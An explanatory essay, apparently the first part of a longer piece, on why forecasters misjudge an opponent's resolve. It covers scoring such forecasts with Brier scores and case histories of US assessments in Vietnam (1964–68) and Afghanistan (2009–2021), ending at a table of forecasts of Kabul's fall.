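# Why forecasters misjudge an opponent's resolve, and what AI advisers inherit

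## What resolve is, and how a forecast about it can be scored

In the study of war and diplomacy, resolve is how much loss a side will accept, and for how long, before giving up an aim. Governments have to estimate it whenever they threaten an opponent, bomb one or promise to defend an ally. Political scientists use it to explain why deterrence holds and why large states lose small wars. In *Resolve in international politics*, a lecture to an American military audience, Kertzer (2019) called it "our favorite explanatory variable" and listed fifteen strands of research that depend on it. Governments' estimates of resolve have often been badly wrong, and officials and researchers now put the same questions to language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text.

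Capability is what a side can physically do with its troops, weapons, money and supplies, regardless of what it is willing to do. Kertzer treats capability and resolve as separate influences on the outcome of a conflict.

Military analysts usually use the term "will to fight", meaning the disposition and decision of soldiers, units or governments to fight and keep fighting. The term is broader than resolve because it applies to platoons as well as governments, and a determined government may have an army without it. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American armed forces, therefore defines it separately for military units and governments. *Structuring Cultural Analyses* (Connable, 2022) gives the national definition as a government's determination to sustain operations for some objective even when success looks less likely or the sacrifices grow. The 2025 edition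 of the US Army's operations manual uses the phrase 18 times, but *Preventing an Unacknowledged Assumption* (McIntyre, 2026) found that US doctrine has never defined it.

A breaking point is the level of loss at which, on somebody's assumption, an opponent stops fighting or concedes.

### A weak side that holds and a strong side that quits

Suppose Lowland, a country of 50 million people with 500,000 soldiers, goes to war over a border valley with Upland, which has 5 million people and 50,000 soldiers. Lowland's government wants the valley for a mine, while a tenth of all Uplanders live there. Lowland's army kills three enemy soldiers for each one it loses and wins nearly every battle. But Lowland's government will call off the war once it has lost 5,000 soldiers, and Upland's will keep fighting until it has lost 20,000. When Lowland has lost 5,000, Upland has lost 15,000 and is still fighting,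 so Lowland withdraws with 99% of its army alive.

Upland is weak and resolute here, and Lowland is strong and irresolute. A forecaster who compared only the armies would have picked the wrong winner. But if Lowland's government would accept slightly more deaths, say 7,000, Upland reaches its limit of 20,000 first and surrenders the valley. The armies and the rate of killing are the same in both versions. Only Lowland's limit differs, and Upland's generals cannot see it, while Lowland's own ministers may not know it until the deaths occur.

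### Why nobody can measure resolve in advance

Resolve is an opponent's response to losses, so an analyst cannot observe it before the losses happen, the way they can count tanks on a satellite photograph. RAND's 2018 study of national will to fight concluded that there is no scientific way to measure it and offered indicators instead: whether a government grows readier to make sacrifices, to adjust its strategy as costs and expectations change, and to take risks. All of these appear once a war is under way, which is too late for somebody deciding whether to start one. Leaders also have reasons to overstate their determination before a war.

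The evidence available in advance is easy to misread. Connable recounts that in 1916 German intelligence officers mistook French units rotating out of the front line for deserters and thought French prisoners seemed demoralised, as prisoners generally are. The German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, attacked at Verdun believing that one sharp defeat would make the French collapse. The battle lasted ten months, and the French did not collapse.

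Observers cannot see resolve, so they infer it from things they can observe. In experiments that Kertzer ran with colleagues, members of the public read descriptions of countries in a dispute, with details that varied, and judged which would stand firm. They relied heavily on capabilities, and also on stakes, signals and past behaviour. When the team repeated the exercise with 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament, the answers were very similar. Strength is a reasonable clue, because a rich country can bear a given loss more easily. But observers who rely on it can mistake strength for resolve, as an observer of the valley war would have done.

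Definitions of resolve can also be circular. A summary of the same lecture, SMA's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), defines resolve as the ability to stand firm while others back down. If that is all resolve means, an analyst can identify who had it only by seeing who stood firm, and cannot then use it to explain the result. Kertzer avoided this problem by measuring the components of resolve separately. In experiments on Americans, he varied the stakes of a military intervention and measured respondents' personal traits in settings outside politics. He also analysed great-power interventions from 1946 to 2003. He found that resolve depended on stakes and traits in combination, and that it still helped to explain outcomes when he measured it independently of those outcomes. Kertzer (2017), in *Resolve, Time, and Risk*, traces part of the variation to people's patience and their attitude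 to risk. This is good evidence that resolve is real and has causes, but it helps forecasters less because they cannot survey an enemy cabinet.

Resolve can also change over time. Bills (2026) points out in *The Will to Fight* that a side can hold the stronger will for months or years and then collapse after a single engagement. Resolve can also recover. Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967 and left its army in disgrace, but six years later the same armed forces surprised Israeli planners with their discipline. Outsiders often cannot tell whether resolve has changed or they misjudged it earlier. In 1968 the American commander in Vietnam, General Creighton Abrams, described South Vietnam's 18th Division as "miserable". In 1975, while the rest of the army was falling apart, the division held off a force three times its size near Xuan Loc. Connable treats this as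 a failure of assessment, which it may have been, but the division could also have changed in those seven years.

### Breaking points as fixed lines and as odds

The valley war used the simplest kind of breaking point, a fixed threshold. Upland fights on until losses reach 20,000 dead, then stops. Designers of war games have liked this rule because a computer can use it to determine when to end a battle. In a looser version, the chance of giving up rises gradually with losses.

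Helmbold (1971), in *Decision in Battle*, tested the looser version for RAND. In the simulations he considered, each side draws a casualty fraction at random before the battle and loses when its casualties reach that fraction. A "break curve" F(u) gives the probability that this fraction is no greater than u. (A fixed line is the special case in which F jumps from 0 to 1 at one value.) The method also assumes that the same curves apply to every battle, and that a given level of attacker casualties always goes with the same level of defender casualties. The relation between the two sides' losses therefore cannot depend on who wins, because the winner is just the side whose casualties have not yet reached its fraction.

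In records of 1,080 battles it did depend on who won. Whether they were attacking or defending, the losers had lost roughly twice the share of their men that the winners had. Helmbold judged the hypothesis untenable, but his result counts against the hypothesis and its accompanying assumptions together, so the mistake could be the assumption that the two sides' losses rise in step. He also showed that a break curve can describe a commander who reconsiders at every moment based on his own casualties alone, but not one who also considers the enemy's.

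The record of whole wars, like that of battles, shows no standard level of losses at which a side gives up. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, compared battle deaths as a share of prewar population. Japan surrendered in 1945 after losing about 1.4%, while Paraguay won its war with Bolivia in the 1930s despite losing 5.6%.

A usable forecast has to give the probability that Upland's government gives up within a year, given a certain number of dead, a certain amount at stake and a certain amount of help on the way. Say the chance is 20% at 10,000 dead. A neighbour's promise of ammunition might cut it to 10%. If Lowland's troops start expelling the people of the valley, the stakes rise and the chance may fall again, even if the number of dead stays the same. More deaths can also make a government less likely to give up, contrary to the assumption behind attrition,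 the strategy of wearing an opponent down through accumulated losses. *National Will to Fight*, the summary of RAND's study by McNerney, Connable and colleagues, reports that in some scenarios inflicting casualties is more likely to strengthen an adversary's will than to weaken it. The researchers based this on interviews and fifteen historical cases and did not test it statistically.

### Four questions that sound like one

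People who ask how a war will go are usually asking several of these at once:

1. Will there be a war?
2. Who will win?
3. How long will it last?
4. Will one side stop while it could still fight on?

An analyst who foresaw Lowland's invasion and expected Upland to collapse within a month would have been right about the outbreak but wrong about what followed. The two forecasts depend on different evidence. Troops massing at a border are good evidence that an invasion is coming, but almost no evidence of how the other side will respond. RAND's study excludes the decision to start a war from its definition of will to fight. Forecasts of how long a war will last have their own statistics, such as the hazard rate, which is the chance that a war still going at the start of a period ends within it.

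Resolve matters most to the fourth question, and the yes-or-no answer to it is nearly always yes. Helmbold notes that annihilation is rare in battle except where retreat is impossible, as on the island of Iwo Jima, where the defenders lost practically everyone. A weakening side normally withdraws, or surrenders if it cannot. Japan's government did much the same on a national scale, surrendering before any invasion of the home islands although some of its generals wanted a last battle there. A forecast that "one side will give up" is therefore nearly always right, but it is useless unless it says which side and by when. Without a date, "they will break" can never be proved wrong, because they could still break later.

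### Scoring a forecast

Many official forecasts don't include a number either. Connable recommends the scale of Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst who matched phrases to odds, so that "probable" meant roughly three chances in four. Once forecasts have numbers and dates, there are two common ways to check a forecaster.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the events she puts at 90% occur. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst gives a 90% chance that Upland will quit within a year and another gives 60%, and Upland holds out. The first scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

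| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If opponents in Upland's position quit six times in ten, an analyst who always says 90% averages 0.33 over many such wars, and one who always says 60% averages 0.24. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25, better than the overconfident analyst. But in each of the six wars in ten where the opponent quits, the overconfident analyst has the best score of the three.

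One failed forecast therefore proves little. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% is wrong one time in ten, and a well-known war may be one of those times. Mueller complained that writers on Vietnam assumed the decisions were bad because the policy failed. He thought the American belief in a breaking point was mistaken but reasonable, given the base rate (how often something has happened in comparable past cases). Almost no country in the hundred international wars since 1816 had lost as much as 2% of its population in battle.

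A run of errors in the same direction is harder to excuse because it suggests that the method is biased, whereas errors in both directions might come from bad luck or the difficulty of the subject. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of the opponent quitting in each of ten wars and only three opponents quit, the chance of a result that poor from well-calibrated forecasts is less than one in a thousand.

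That calculation assumes ten separate tests, which real forecasts seldom provide. Twenty officials who read the same intelligence report in the same month have made something closer to one forecast than twenty. The sample is also skewed, because historians write more about opponents who held out than about those who gave up roughly as their enemies had hoped, such as the guerrillas in Malaya and the Philippines. Forecasters also err in both directions. McIntyre cites Senator Angus King's remark at a 2022 hearing that within a single year the United States had underestimated the Ukrainians' will to fight and overestimated that of the Afghan army it had trained. Always expecting people to fight harder than Washington thinks would have improved the Ukrainian forecast and made the Afghan one worse.

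The older cases that test these ideas are Vietnam from 1964 to 1968 and Afghanistan from 2009 to 2021. The recent ones are Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026, where language models made forecasts alongside officials.

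## Vietnam: the search for North Vietnam's breaking point, 1964 to 1968

France gave up its colony in Vietnam in 1954. The settlement left a Communist government in Hanoi ruling the North and a government friendly to the United States in Saigon ruling the South. Ten years later the southern government was losing to the Viet Cong, southern insurgents whom Hanoi directed and increasingly reinforced with its own troops. President Lyndon Johnson began regular bombing of the North early in 1965 and landed Marines in the South that March. By late summer 1967 the United States had 450,000 troops in the country, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*.

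Johnson wanted to make Hanoi leave the South alone without overthrowing its government, and that limited aim made a breaking point seem likely. As Mueller reconstructs the reasoning, Germany and Japan had been fighting for their existence in 1945, whereas Hanoi could stop whenever it liked and go on ruling the North. At some level of losses, the South would no longer be worth the fight. Nobody doubted that American firepower could increase those losses, but it was unclear how heavy they had to be. General William Westmoreland, who commanded the American forces, wrote in 1965 that the enemy would see that victory was impossible "and then would not be willing to endure further punishment".

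The United States sought North Vietnam's breaking point through attrition. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara (1965), in *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson*, proposed that allied troops keep attacking the enemy's main units, forcing them to fight harder and use up supplies faster, while aircraft and ships attacked their supply routes.

Officials imagined several ways the war might end. Walt Rostow, then head of policy planning at the State Department, thought the guerrillas might become discouraged and fade away, as guerrillas had in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines. Others hoped for a face-saving deal. The Communists had accepted one in Korea in 1953, and in 1954 the Vietnamese Communists themselves had settled for half the country. Some also hoped that the Soviet Union, which supplied the North and feared a wider war, would press Hanoi to moderate.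 Johnson's aide Bill Moyers recalled a belief in the White House that the President could reason with the Russians "and they would deliver". All of these endings depended on punishment, because a faction in Hanoi that wanted to stop, or a patron in Moscow that wanted Hanoi to stop, would need heavy losses to point to.

### Even odds by 1967 or 1968

Mueller took the forecasts with target dates from the *Pentagon Papers*, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. In mid-1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, put the chance of success by 1968 at fifty-fifty. At the end of that year McNamara gave the same odds for early 1967. Readers interpreted Westmoreland's mid-1965 timetable, which gave no odds, as offering a reasonable hope of destroying the enemy's forces by the end of 1967.

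Westmoreland later objected that this common reading was inaccurate. According to the historian John Prados's summary of the plan in Westmoreland's memoirs, allied troops would stem the enemy's advance through the first half of 1966, then attack his base areas, which might take a year and a half. They would then mop up the remaining enemy forces or, failing that, keep them outside South Vietnam's borders. The common reading is understandable, since eighteen months from the middle of 1966 ends in December 1967. But estimating how long the offensive might take is a weaker claim than predicting that it would succeed, and the last phase allowed for the enemy's survival.

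The two numerical forecasts were not overconfident. Each gave even odds of success by a certain date, and success came by neither date, so each has a Brier score of 0.25. Others seem to have been more confident. Moyers remembered an unspoken feeling that when it came to it "the other people would fold". Even odds were apparently enough for officials to go to war, because they had already rejected the alternatives. The Pentagon Papers' *Phase I in the Build-up of U.S. Forces* traces the 1965 troop decision to a debate about objectives: once officials agreed that they would neither leave nor settle for a stalemate, the larger deployment made more sense than a smaller one.

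### From 950,765 bodies to 3% of a population

American and South Vietnamese units reported the enemy dead after each fight, and commanders used this "body count" to measure progress. The Defense Department's total for 1965 to 1974 was 950,765 Communist dead, compared with 46,498 Americans and 220,357 South Vietnamese.

Officers had an incentive to report high body counts, and some units counted bodies twice or included civilians. The counts also missed some deaths, because the Communists hid their dead and artillery and air strikes killed people whom nobody counted. One study compared the 1966 count with 70 captured documents and confirmed it to within 1.8%, but the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office reviewed the same documents and concluded that the count was at least 30% too high. In 1974 a former officer, Douglas Kinnard, sent a questionnaire to the 173 army generals who had held commands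 in the war. Of the two-thirds who replied, 61% said the count was often inflated, 26% called it accurate within reason and 3% thought it too low.

Mueller estimated that 500,000 to 600,000 Communists died. The Pentagon's critics had suggested taking 30% off the official total, which would leave about 665,000, so his cut was deeper. His range is roughly twice the combined American and South Vietnamese deaths, which he thought plausible given American firepower and the Communists' losses in their big offensives. In 1969 the journalist Oriana Fallaci asked the North's commander, General Vo Nguyen Giap, about the American figure of half a million dead, and he answered, "That's quite exact." The war lasted six more years and included the 1972 offensive, in which at least 50,000 Communists died by the estimates Mueller cites. If Giap was telling the truth, the final total was probably above Mueller's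 range, and Mueller says his estimate may be conservative.

He calculated the death rate using a population of 20 million. The North had 15.9 million people at its 1960 census, and he added about four million of the South's roughly 14 million because many southerners sided with Hanoi and the Viet Cong recruited from them. The deaths came to 2.5 to 3% of that total.

The rate depends on which population and death toll are used. Dividing by all 30 million Vietnamese lowers it to between 1.7 and 2%. Using the historian Guenter Lewy's lower estimate of 444,000 dead with Mueller's own population figure gives 2.2%. All of these rates are above Japan's 1.4%, but only some are clearly above the 2% that almost no country had reached in the wars Mueller used for comparison.

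| Side and war | Battle deaths as share of prewar population | How it ended for them |
|---|---|---|
| Paraguay, 1932–35 | 5.6% | Won |
| Soviet Union, Second World War | 4.4% | Won |
| Germany, Second World War | 4.4% | Lost, under occupation |
| France, First World War | 3.3% | Won |
| Bolivia, 1932–35 | 3.2% | Lost |
| Vietnamese Communists, 1965–74 | 2.5–3% | Won |
| Germany, First World War | 2.7% | Lost |
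| Japan, Second World War | 1.4% | Surrendered before invasion |

### Whether the mistake was reasonable

Mueller bases his defence of American officials on that 2% figure. The few countries that lost a larger share were mostly industrial powers fighting for survival in the world wars.

The right-hand column of the table weakens this argument. Paraguay, France and the Soviet Union won, so their losses show only that they could bear at least that much. Germany stopped in 1945 because foreign armies had overrun it. Among the hundreds of participants that lost less than 2%, some must have won while losing little, and others must have lost a province and made peace. Their losses show how much countries usually lose in wars, not how much their governments would have tolerated. Paraguay and Bolivia also don't fit the survival explanation well, since they were fighting over the Chaco, a thinly settled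 borderland.

A better base rate would come from wars between a stronger side and a more determined one. Mueller cites a 1972 study of 40 international wars in which Steven Rosen found that the side that was stronger but less willing to bear costs won about 60% of the time. Nobody had that figure in 1965, but it is close to the odds that McNaughton and McNamara gave. On this evidence the forecasts were reasonable, and Mueller's defence of them is more convincing than his explanation.

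Some critics argued that only an invasion of the North, or a credible threat of one, could have worked, as it had with Japan. Mueller had three replies. Attrition had worn down Germany before its defeat in 1918 and Russia before it left the war in 1917. Hanoi had milder ways out than any of the powers in the world wars. And in Korea the Communists had accepted the prewar border although the United States never really threatened to invade China. The Korean example is the weakest. Mueller puts Communist battle deaths there below 0.2% of the combined population, but China's population makes up nearly all of that denominator, and his own footnote says that North Korea alone may have lost 6%. (He answers that the North Koreans had lost their war well before that point and that only China's entry saved them.)

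In a comment printed with Mueller's article, Richard Betts of the Brookings Institution argued that the milder ways out were also open to Washington, and were milder for it than for Hanoi. He compared the article to the sound of one hand clapping. In his account both sides had limits, but who governed Vietnam mattered far more to the Vietnamese Communists than to the Americans. Hanoi "preferred endless war to defeat", while the American public came to prefer defeat to endless war. Frederick Brown, a State Department official, went further, arguing that unification defined the North's national purpose and that its leaders saw the war as the latest stage of a two-thousand-year struggle for independence.

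Mueller agreed that Washington had undervalued unification, but he still distinguished between losing the South and losing everything. He pointed out that the Vietnamese had suffered far smaller losses in their earlier struggles and had also lived under foreign rule for long periods. He added that the American stake had shrunk during the war. After late 1965 the Communists were crushed in Indonesia and China turned inward, so South Vietnam mattered less as a barrier to communism.

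Forecasters could not have learned Hanoi's limit from its leaders' speeches alone. Ho Chi Minh, the North's president, said in 1966 that if the Americans wanted to make war for twenty years, his side would too. He also predicted that the Americans would kill ten of his people for each soldier they lost and would still tire first. But Johnson was making similar promises: "We will not grow tired." In hindsight, Ho was serious and Johnson was mistaken. Interviews with prisoners were more informative. Konrad Kellen, who studied enemy morale for RAND, thought it was higher than that of Nazi soldiers and could not see how to break it without killing more people "than could be in anybody's interest".

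### What analysts had already told officials

Mueller's defence assumes that a general record of past wars was the best guide available in 1965, but officials also had evidence about this enemy, much of it from their own staff. The fullest account is Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. Ford worked on Vietnam for the CIA from 1952 and took part in some of the episodes he describes. He admits that this is a hazard, but he quotes extensively from the agency's files.

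The first episode concerned the strength of an ally, South Vietnam. In February 1963 the intelligence agencies drafted a joint forecast, a National Intelligence Estimate, that described the South's army as badly led and demoralised. The CIA's director, John McCone, sent it back and told the drafters to consult "the people who know Vietnam best", who were mostly the officials and commanders running the war. General Paul Harkins, the commander in Saigon, wanted the draft to acknowledge "steady and notable progress". Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded in the Pacific, objected that Americans should not repeat Radio Hanoi's accusation that the South's soldiers raped and pillaged. The drafters stood firm, and one reported that military intelligence officers had heard the same complaints from nearly every returning officer they interviewed. But their superiors gave in, and the version of April 1963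 opened with the claim that Communist progress "has been blunted". Riots broke out in the South within four weeks, and in November its president was killed in a coup.

McCone later apologised to the head of the estimates office. Ford thinks McCone overruled the office largely because it had recently judged that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba. In an interview long afterwards, Westmoreland called Harkins's dealings with McNamara too optimistic.

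Rostow argued that the threat or use of bombing would make North Vietnam call off the war. He reasoned that the North now had factories it would not want to lose, that it would fear becoming dependent on China, and that its allies would fear a wider war. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, led an interagency group of 12 that tested this argument and reported on 1 March 1964. The group thought it "not likely" that the North would call off the war, even if it could, and expected a pause at most. Ford found no sign that Rostow told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the group had rejected his argument.

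The Pentagon then tested the idea in a war game. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, three teams of about 15 people played the United States, its opponents and a control group from 6 to 9 April 1964. When the American team bombed, the team playing Hanoi sent more troops south. The American team ended up choosing between a wider war that might bring in China and a retreat that would damage American credibility. Senior officials, including the Air Force chief Curtis LeMay and the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, played SIGMA II that September and again reached a stalemate. In that game's scenario, the president sent Marines on 26 February 1965, ten days before Johnson did.

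Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that a series of war games from 1962 to 1967 kept producing the same result. LeMay complained that the designers had given airpower too little weight, and McNamara thought they had put emotion above rational calculation of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results passed from McNamara to Johnson. But Under Secretary of State George Ball asked Rusk why the government was considering air attacks after a game had shown they would not work.

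The games provided less independent evidence than their number suggests. Americans played Hanoi, and several of them, including Ford, who took part in SIGMA I, already doubted that bombing would work. Such games show what well-informed Americans expected Hanoi to do. Even so, that was more specific to Vietnam than a table of casualties in other countries' wars.

The analysts were not consistent either. In October 1964 the agencies jointly estimated that Hanoi, under gradually increasing air attack, would probably suspend its military attacks in the South for a while and renew the insurgency later. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, correctly expecting more attacks instead. By November another panel again doubted that bombing would work. Its members noted that the North was a country of largely self-sufficient villages, which bombing would hardly affect, and that Hanoi's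 leaders believed they could gradually wear down American will. When Rusk, McNamara and William Bundy, who chaired the wider working group, briefed the President that month, none of them mentioned these doubts.

In April 1965, after the Marines had landed, Ford wrote to McCone that the chances were "considerably better than even" that the United States would have to disengage well short of its objectives. Ford's forecast is the only one of the period that included a rough probability and got the outcome right, although he set no date. McCone also doubted that ground troops would succeed and warned that they would get "mired down in combat in the jungle", but he recommended much heavier bombing.

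One CIA assessment from 1965 seems more optimistic, and Mueller cites it against the claim that intelligence was always gloomy. It concluded that Hanoi would probably change its basic strategy, "at least for a period of time", if it saw no prospect of early victory, was under damaging attack, and had no grounds for hope that it could outlast the United States. McNamara accepted this conclusion. Almost any government would reconsider under the last condition. Hanoi never lost that hope, so the forecast was never tested, but an official who remembered the "probably" and forgot the conditions would have found it encouraging.

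### Whether Hanoi could replace its losses

Westmoreland described the North as "an enemy with limited manpower" and argued that each time it rebuilt its units, its men were less well trained. Some military leaders apparently believed they could exhaust its supply of young men, but Defense Department analysts calculated that this was physically impossible.

CIA's *The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist*, a secret memorandum of August 1966, estimated that the Communists had lost 80,000 to 90,000 people in the South in 1965 and would lose 105,000 to 120,000 in 1966. These totals include the captured, the seriously wounded and deserters as well as the dead. Each year 107,000 to 115,000 physically fit men in the North turned 18. Even if every Communist loss in 1966 had been a northerner, one year's fit 18-year-olds would roughly have replaced them. The North had 2.1 to 2.3 million fit men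 aged 15 to 49, and Hanoi could also move women into men's jobs and call up students.

Losses measured as a percentage of prewar population don't show how much time a side had to replace them. Germany lost 2.7% of its prewar population in a little over four years of the First World War. The Vietnamese Communists lost a similar share over ten years, while new recruits came of age.

Attrition was hurting the Viet Cong, however. The CIA expected them to replace their 1966 losses by recruiting but to fall short in 1967, when northerners would have to fill the gap. That would strain the North's limited supply of skilled people and leaders, though not its supply of soldiers. This partly supports Westmoreland's point about quality.

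Bombing had not cut off supplies, and after almost 18 months of it the North's transport system was working better than when the raids began. The allies outnumbered the Communists six to one overall, but when the CIA compared only the battalions available to attack, the two sides were nearly equal.

The memorandum's principal findings were that the Communists were not winning but perhaps not losing either, and that they might be disappointed but did "not yet seem to be discouraged". It identified no pressure severe enough to force them into a major change of strategy within eight or nine months. It predicted that Hanoi's leaders would take stock by late spring 1967 if the pressure continued and they found nothing to encourage them. They might then consider bringing in China, quietly reducing the fighting, or negotiating, which the memorandum described as the most likely course.

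The eight or nine months passed as they had forecast. Then, at the Tet holiday in January 1968, the Communists attacked across the whole of South Vietnam, hoping to bring down the Saigon government. Hanoi's attack was not on the list. About 30,000 Communists died, and the attack failed in its immediate aim. But Johnson authorised no further increase in troops after that March, and he stopped bombing the North before the end of the year.

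The CIA also misjudged the American public's breaking point. Its analysts wrote in 1966 that Hanoi "almost certainly" overestimated the strength of American opposition to the war and that its leaders drew "invalid parallels" with French opinion in the 1950s. The analysts may have been right about opposition at the time, but the parallel proved a good one, and Hanoi forecast American opinion better than Washington did.

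Attrition also requires knowing how large the enemy force is. The memorandum warned that the figure of 110,000 for the Viet Cong's irregulars might need "drastic upward revision". According to Ford, political pressure in 1967 instead produced an official estimate of enemy troops well below the real total. In a critique of a CBS documentary about the affair, the historian Edwin Moise cautions against assuming that the White House was uninformed, because the President seems to have known of matters that official reports left out.

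By then the forecasters disagreed. Time's *Round Two* reported that McNamara, after visiting Vietnam in October 1966, recommended that Johnson level off the bombing. By May 1967 McNamara wanted a political settlement. Westmoreland said in 1967 that the Americans would "just go on bleeding them" until Hanoi reassessed. That November, about two months before Tet, Johnson brought him home to reassure the public, and he told journalists that the end was beginning "to come into view". In DocsTeach's *Reporters Question General Westmoreland*, one reporter asks why none of the phases Westmoreland had outlined mentioned a North Vietnamese surrender.

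### Why nobody acted on the doubts

According to Harold Ford in *Unpopular Pessimism*, CIA analysts relied on long experience of Indochina, not on a secret source or special method. They had often followed the region longer than their military counterparts, and had watched France lose there after its own run of optimistic reports. They believed that the Communists had captured Vietnamese nationalism and that the Saigon government was weak. They were not responsible for training the South's army or running the bombing, so they also had less reason to report that these were going well.

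The analysts' doubts competed with reassuring reports from the field and a common belief among senior officials that Moscow and Beijing were running the war. Kennedy and Johnson had each said they would not be the president who lost Vietnam, as the Democrats had supposedly lost China. Ford concedes that the analysts had fixed ideas of their own. They gave no clear warning of Tet, and they later underestimated the supplies reaching the Viet Cong through Cambodia.

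The commanders had the worst record on the facts. They overrated South Vietnam's army, overstated enemy losses, and believed they could exhaust the enemy even though its yearly supply of recruits was known. The analysts were right more often than anyone else about whether bombing would make Hanoi stop, but some of their most authoritative formal estimates were wrong, including those of April 1963 and October 1964.

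Most of the responsibility belongs to the policymakers. Their estimates of the odds were defensible, and Mueller is right that it was not foolish to expect Hanoi to have some limit. But they asked for better evidence several times in 1964, received it, and did not pass it to the President. McNamara eventually agreed that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong".

A better forecast might not have changed the decision. Ford writes that the officials' chief concern was America's position in the world rather than Vietnam itself. A president who thinks leaving would be worse for him than trying and failing may go to war even when the chance of success is far below half.

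## Afghanistan: an opponent that outlasted the war and an ally that collapsed, 2009 to 2021

The United States drove the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan, from power at the end of 2001 and helped set up a new government in Kabul. Within a few years the Taliban had returned as insurgents, with leaders sheltering in Pakistan. American officials then underestimated the Taliban's resolve and overestimated the Afghan army's. They expected military pressure to weaken the Taliban, but the Taliban outlasted them. They also expected the Afghan army to hold for months or years after American troops left, but it collapsed before the last of them had gone.

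### The surge and the Taliban's staying power

In December 2009 President Barack Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops to reverse the Taliban's momentum and start bringing them home after 18 months. The Afghan army and police would grow to 352,000 and begin to take over security in mid-2011. His administration opened contacts with the Taliban in 2010, and officials hoped that battlefield losses would make Taliban leaders more willing to settle. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2021 that 97,000 American and 41,000 other NATO troops were in the country at the peak in 2011.

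The fullest official account of what followed is *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the US government's Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). General David Petraeus, who headed the American military command for the region in 2009, told SIGAR that nobody had discussed the 2011 date with the commanders until two days before Obama announced it. Obama later set 2014 as the date for combat troops to leave. "We went from an end-state to an end date," said John Allen, one of the generals who ran the war. Attrition depends on an opponent expecting further losses, and the Taliban now knew roughly how long the heaviest losses would last.

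The handover took place on schedule, but the Afghan forces could not hold the country alone. In April 2013 the coalition's commander, General Joseph Dunford, told senators that the Afghans were leading 80% of conventional operations. Eleven months later he told them that Afghan forces would begin to deteriorate once the coalition left, and that only the pace was in doubt. In 2015 the Taliban captured Kunduz, the first provincial capital they had taken since the war began, and an Afghan army corps in Helmand collapsed. Obama had meant to leave only an embassy-sized force by the end of 2016, but he left 8,400 troops.

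The Taliban also grew. Jonathan Schroden, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, told Task & Purpose that American officials had put their strength at 20,000 to 30,000 in 2014. By early 2021 he put their core fighters at about 60,000, although some of that increase may reflect better counting. The share of districts under government control fell from 72% in 2015 to 54% in late 2018, according to official American figures.

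In 2017 President Donald Trump again tried to pressure the Taliban into negotiating, this time with more troops and looser rules for air strikes. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019, the most since at least 2009, and Afghan officials told SIGAR that their forces were regaining ground that year. The pressure may have helped bring the Taliban to negotiate, but Washington was the side that gave up its aim. The agreement they signed in Doha in February 2020 gave the Taliban their main demand, the departure of all foreign troops. In return, the Taliban promised not to attack those troops, to keep terrorists from using Afghanistan against the United States and its allies, and to talk to the Kabul government, which had no part in the deal.

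The Taliban might have settled if they had believed the Americans would stay indefinitely. Neither campaign tested this, because the first came with a departure date and the president who ordered the second had publicly called the war "a complete waste".

### Eleven forecasts of how long Kabul would last

On 14 April 2021 President Joe Biden announced that all American troops and military contractors would leave Afghanistan by 11 September. Forecasts of what would follow reached the public piecemeal, mostly through leaks. Intelligence agencies had prepared the earliest of these in 2020 for the Trump administration. When the Deccan Herald carried a New York Times story about that forecast in March 2021, officials who wanted to keep troops in the country were using it to argue their case.

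The Wall Street Journal later reviewed nearly two dozen classified assessments from four agencies, including the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and the Daily Sabah summarised the results. Other estimates appeared in The New York Times, OODA Loop's *Afghan Government Could Collapse Six Months After U.S. Withdrawal* (2021) and Reuters' *Taliban could take over Kabul in 90 days* (2021). Canada's defence chief gave his country's estimates in testimony on openparliament.ca. The table also includes a public statement by the American envoy Zalmay Khalilzad, which Code and Dagger recounts, and one by Biden, which WSGW carried.

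| Date in 2021 | Forecaster | Forecast | Days until Kabul fell | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | US intelligence | Taliban could control most of the country two to three years after a withdrawal without a settlement | About 140 | Deccan Herald |
| 1 April | Canadian military | Taliban would probably defeat the Afghan forces and take most big cities (no date) | 136 | openparliament.ca |
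| April | Khalilzad | Government would not collapse | Over 100 | Code and Dagger |
| 27 April | US intelligence | Takeover at least 18 months away | 110 | The New York Times |
| 17 May | CIA | Government would fall by the end of the year | 90 | Daily Sabah |
| 7 June | DIA | Government would continue to hold Kabul | 69 | Daily Sabah |
| By mid-June | US intelligence | Taliban would take full control within two years | About 60 | Daily Sabah |
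| June | US intelligence | Government could collapse as soon as six months after the withdrawal | About 60 | OODA Loop |
| 8 July | Canadian military | Government had six months at most | 38 | openparliament.ca |
| 8 July | Biden | "Highly unlikely" that the Taliban would overrun everything | 38 | WSGW |
| 11 August | US defence official, citing intelligence | Taliban could isolate Kabul in 30 days and take it in 90 | 4 | Reuters |

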